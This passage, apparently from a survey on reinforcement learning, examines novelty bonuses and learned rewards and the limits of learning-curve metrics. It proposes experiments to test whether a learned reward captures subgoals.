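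A novelty bonus can make a subgoal attractive without representing it. Suppose the robot in the key-and-door example has visited all 100 cells of its room many times. Once it picks up the key, every cell counts as new because the robot has never been there with the key. A count bonus therefore rewards taking the key, but it would also reward taking a useless ball. The robot can earn even more by moving the key around, since 100 positions for the key and 100 for the robot make 10,000 states, so opening the door is only one of many ways to earn the bonus.

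A perfect measure of information would not solve this problem. Viteri and colleagues describe a world with two hidden bits, where the agent can read either one but not both. Both choices are equally informative. If one bit shows which key fits the door and the other shows the colour of the next room, only the task gives the agent a reason to prefer the first.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, compared novelty directly with a reward for progress. In their MysteryPath task, the agent has to find and follow an invisible path, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it went wrong. They trained six kinds of network, with ten runs for each combination of network and reward. The basic reward was 1 for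 success. The progress reward also gave 0.1 for advancing along the path. The table shows success rates for four of the networks, with and without E3B, a bonus for novelty within the episode:

| Network | Success reward | Success reward and E3B | Progress reward | Progress reward and E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (standard memory) | 14% | 18% | 31% | 18% |
| RetNet (newer memory design) | 16% | 56% | 75% | 61% |
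| GatedDeltaNet (newer memory design) | 17% | 63% | 67% | 65% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 5% | 1% |

For the three networks with memory, the progress reward alone did better than the success reward with the E3B bonus, and adding E3B to the progress reward never helped. Another bonus, NovelD, which rewards only first visits within an episode, interfered less and raised GatedDeltaNet from 67% to 82%. The agent without memory did worse with E3B because it found new places but couldn't remember which steps had failed.

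The progress reward's frequency doesn't explain its advantage. When it was replaced with a small reward for returning to familiar tiles, designed to be about as frequent, no network succeeded more than 7% of the time without a bonus. Adding E3B raised the success rate to 55% for RetNet and 62% for GatedDeltaNet. So a bonus can make up for an unhelpful reward, but rewarding the right events usually worked better.

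The bonus was much easier to reuse, however. In a second task, where the agent had to look for an object and remember it, E3B raised the success rates of three networks from chance by 42 to 48 percentage points. In a third, which showed the agent a fixed sequence to repeat, there was nothing to look for and the bonus made little difference. The bonus had the same formula and weight in all three tasks, whereas the progress reward required knowing where the hidden path lay.

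## What learning curves can and cannot show about subgoals

Most experiments so far have measured how quickly agents learned with a given reward, or how often they succeeded after a fixed amount of training. Either measure can improve because the reward marks subgoals, because it makes agents explore, or because it happens to suit one layout. Bonet and Geffner attribute the emphasis on speed to the lack of a language for subgoals. That is one cause, but some of the others would apply even to a reward that captured subgoals perfectly.

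### Four measures of learning

Let h(t) be an agent's performance after t steps of training, such as its recent success rate. Researchers summarize the curve of h in four main ways:

- Steps to threshold is the first t at which h(t) reaches a chosen level τ, or min{t : h(t) ≥ τ}.
- Area under the curve is the average of h over the whole training budget. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) estimates it as the mean of all recorded values, and Metoyer does the same.
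- Final performance is the average of h near the end of training.
- Solve rate is the share of independent runs whose final performance passes a set level, such as 90%.

Suppose agents A and B fail every episode at first and then jump to full success, A after 0.4 million steps and B after 1.6 million. If every run goes the same way, the measures are:

| Measure | A, 2 million steps | B, 2 million steps | A, 1 million steps | B, 1 million steps |
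|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to threshold | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 0.4 million | not reached |
| Area | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Final performance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Solve rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With a large enough training budget, agents A and B both learn the task, and A learns it faster. With a smaller budget, training ends before B succeeds, so B looks incapable of learning the task. An agent that needs more time and an agent that will never succeed have the same learning curve until one of them succeeds. When only A succeeds within a fixed budget, the curves therefore can't show whether B is slower or unable to learn the task.

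Metoyer ran into this problem when choosing tasks. After 1 million steps, agents with a novelty bonus were not clearly better than agents with only the task reward on any candidate training task, so Metoyer doubled training to 2 million steps. In the final evaluation on DoorKey-8x8, agents with the bonus had about twice the area under the learning curve as agents without it.

An area of 0.2 is also ambiguous, because it could come from B, from an agent that succeeds in 20% of episodes throughout, or from a group in which one run in five succeeds from the start. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats average reward over training as a measure of speed, while *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) groups the area with final performance as a measure of mastery. Both are partly right, because the area grows when an agent learns sooner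 and when it ends up performing better.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) suggests running an agent for longer to see whether its learning curve levels off. It also warns that the horizontal axis matters. If the axis counts episodes instead of steps, an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode may seem to learn faster than one that finds the goal in 100.

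For learned rewards, it also matters where the curve starts. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes curves that ignore the time spent on earlier tasks from curves that include it. Metoyer's searches used about 2.9 billion steps before the final agents took their first step. Curves that start counting at that first step measure how useful the finished reward is, but leave out the steps used to find it.

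### Lifetime return as an area

Speed is also built into the usual objective. If a lifetime has N episodes with extrinsic returns G₁ to G_N, the undiscounted lifetime return is

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N.

The average height of the learning curve, plotted against episodes, is this sum divided by N. Since N is fixed, ranking reward functions by lifetime return is the same as ranking them by the area under the curve. If A and B play 100-step episodes, a lifetime of 2 million steps contains 20,000 episodes. With a reward of 1 for each success, A earns 16,000 over its lifetime and B earns 4,000, which are 0.8 and 0.2 of the maximum.

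Zheng and colleagues discounted later rewards in their experiments, so they did not optimize exactly this area. The discount favours quick results even more.

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for small programs that compute a curiosity reward, scoring them by undiscounted lifetime return. The two best programs matched or beat published exploration bonuses on tasks ranging from gridworlds to simulated robots. To save computation, the search also stopped a run early if its performance fell well below that of the best programs at the same point in training. This adds to the preference for speed, because the search may discard a reward that starts slowly but would have ended well.

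A search with this objective favours a reward for subgoals only if rewarding them makes agents learn faster. If a reward for visiting new cells gets agents to the goal sooner than a reward for holding the key, the search will favour the reward for new cells.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes another objective, which ignores the first K episodes of a lifetime and adds up only the later returns. With K = 16,000, A and B would both score 4,000, so B's slow start would no longer count against it. But every reward that led to success by then would score the same, whether or not it marked subgoals. Training on problems where the key moves and the grids vary in size might do more to steer a search toward a reward for holding the key.

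Even a perfect subgoal reward may only make learning faster, because if it is potential-based, it leaves the best policies unchanged. In the Pacman experiment of Zhai and colleagues, the advantage of rewarding pellets had almost disappeared by the end of training. Reporting faster learning is reasonable because we would expect it from a reward that captures subgoals, but many other rewards have the same effect.

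### Practical reasons for measuring speed

Most reinforcement-learning benchmarks don't come with a list of correct subgoals. For Delivery, a researcher can compare a learned sketch with one of proven width. There is no such reference for most Atari games or for a walking robot, so even a researcher who plots the learned reward has to judge by eye whether its peaks are subgoals.

Many experiments train and test on a single task. In the 2018 experiments, LIRPG learned a separate reward for each Atari game. If a room never changes, a learning curve may not distinguish a reward for holding the key from a reward for following one fixed path.

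Both problems are harder to notice without a shared language for describing subgoals. *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning* divides the problem of learning subgoals into three questions about what language can represent them, what statements in that language mean, and how a program can learn such statements. For classical planning, sketches provide such a language and define what its statements mean. Without something similar for rewards, the claim that a reward "captures the subgoals" is too vague for an experiment to refute.

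But the habit of comparing performance extends beyond research on subgoals. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the reinforcement-learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference. Of the 144 papers with experiments, 131 compared performance on benchmarks and only 51 included an experiment to test how a method works. A better language for subgoals would make better experiments possible, but researchers would still need a reason to run them.

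### How reliable the curves are

Learning curves can be unreliable even as measures of speed. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and then drew smaller samples from those runs. Papers typically used 3 to 10 runs per game, but reliable comparisons of median scores needed 50 to 100. On another benchmark, Procgen, they estimated that a number of methods published as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating an older method on a randomly chosen task.

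How researchers measure a score can matter as much as the number of runs. One Atari method appeared better than another because its reported score was the highest it reached during training, while the other's was taken at the end of training. When both were measured the same way, the order reversed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises keeping training curves separate from final test results.

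Occasional failures are easy to miss when an experiment has few runs. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5% of runs with a standard algorithm fail badly. The chance that ten runs include no such failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, in which case the results look better and more consistent than they should.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. It needs fewer runs than the median, but it can hide rare successes that matter for subgoals. On Metoyer's held-out task, 4 of 20 runs with the CMA-ES reward succeeded, and dropping the top five scores could remove all four.

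Newer work shows some improvement. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 runs as standard practice. *CRAX* (2026) measured how uncertainty shrinks with more seeds on eight simulated control tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% with 20 seeds because agents sometimes failed to learn. Sparse-reward tasks, where intrinsic rewards are most useful, are likely to have the same problem.

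There is no agreed minimum number of runs for reliable confidence intervals. Agarwal and colleagues found that the bootstrap, a standard way of computing these intervals, worked with as few as ten runs per game when they pooled 26 games. Jordan and colleagues tested the bootstrap with eight algorithms on 14 small tasks and advise against relying on it with fewer than 100 runs per task.

Extra runs don't correct for unequal tuning. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms that learn from fixed datasets and found that careful tuning often changed their ranking. In *CRAX*, changing a single PPO setting raised three methods' scores on one task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake a fourth. If a learned reward is tuned and the baseline isn't, the learned reward could show as large a gain without containing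 anything useful. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on different ones, as Metoyer did.

The largest effects in the experiments on learned rewards are probably real. On Metoyer's held-out task, each of the 20 runs with the CMA-ES reward had a larger area under the learning curve than any of the 20 runs without it. Zheng and colleagues averaged their gridworld curves over 30 seeds. The LIRPG results on Atari are weaker evidence because of the uneven tuning. But testing one finished reward on many new agents shows only how reliably that reward works. To find out whether the method reliably produces such rewards, a researcher would have to repeat the whole search or training.

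### Tests that could reveal subgoals

Jordan and colleagues argue for more experiments that test a specific explanation. As an example, they compared exploration methods in a four-room gridworld. They measured each agent's return from the start and how close its value estimates came to the best possible values in every state. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited states improved its behaviour over more of the grid, which a curve of returns from the start would not show. Four tests could do something similar for learned rewards.

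To test a learned reward on larger problems, a researcher would train it on small grids, fix it, and use it to train new agents on grids two and four times as wide, with more keys and doors. Learning will slow down even with perfect subgoals, because each key is further away. The researcher would therefore compare the learned reward with one built from a known sketch at each size. If the learned reward captures the same structure, its disadvantage should not grow much as the problems get larger.

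**Width between reward peaks.** In a deterministic gridworld, a researcher can list the facts in each state and use a planner to examine the learned reward:

1. Fix the reward function and record the paths of trained agents.
2. Mark the states where the running total of the learned reward rises sharply.
3. From each marked state, run IW(1), then IW(2) and so on, until the search reaches a state with the next kind of rise.
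4. Repeat this in larger problems and check whether the required k stays small.

In Key-Box, IW(1) should be enough to reach each peak if the reward peaks at both the key and the boxes, but IW(2) should be needed if it peaks only at the boxes. For sketches whose rules a planner can follow independently, Bonet and Geffner define a rule's width as the greatest width of any subproblem it creates, which suggests reporting the greatest width for each kind of peak. Because Zheng and colleagues' reward changes as the agent learns, the test should use the reward at a fixed point in the lifetime, such as after the agent has found the best box.

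Besides low width, the reward must have peaks that lead towards the goal in every layout. Otherwise, a reward for standing in an arbitrary corner of an empty grid would qualify.

One test is to use the learned reward to train an agent that learns in a different way. A reward that describes the task should still help, but one that compensates for a particular agent's weakness, like the bonus for the forgetful bird, may not. This test can rule out some explanations, but it doesn't show that the reward captures subgoals. The reward for Random ABC passed it even though that task has no intermediate step to reward.

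An experiment could compare four groups of agents learning the same task. The first would receive only the extrinsic reward, the second the learned reward, the third a reward built from a sketch, and the fourth a placebo that rewards irrelevant events as often as the sketch reward rewards progress. The third and fourth groups would also receive the extrinsic reward, because neither the sketch reward nor the placebo defines the task. In Delivery with five packages, the sketch potential rises ten times on the way to the goal. The placebo could reward the first visit to each of several random cells, with enough cells that an untrained agent earns both rewards about equally often.

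If the learned reward does no better than the placebo, its benefit may come from more frequent feedback alone. If it does about as well as the sketch reward and much better than the placebo, subgoals become a more plausible explanation. If it beats both, it probably contains something else that helps this learner, such as information about how to explore.

Researchers have run parts of all four tests, but apparently never the complete set on one learned reward:

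| Test | Closest experiments | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger problems | Drexler and colleagues tested learned sketches on larger planning problems; Veeriah and colleagues tested learned options in larger mazes | New agents trained on larger problems with a fixed learned reward |
| Width between peaks | Aichmüller and Geffner examined subgoals that their method had restricted to low width | The same measurement for a reward learned without that restriction |
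| Different learner | Zheng and colleagues used new controls and Q-learning in Random ABC | The same test in a task with a subgoal, such as Key-Box |
| Sketch reward and placebo | Metoyer compared searched rewards with one tied by hand to the key and locked door; Malegaonkar and colleagues compared a progress reward with a similarly frequent reward for revisiting tiles | A learned reward, a sketch reward and a placebo in the same task |

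Three of these tests require many new training runs, which create statistical problems. Measuring the width between peaks requires only the finished reward function, some recorded paths and a planner.
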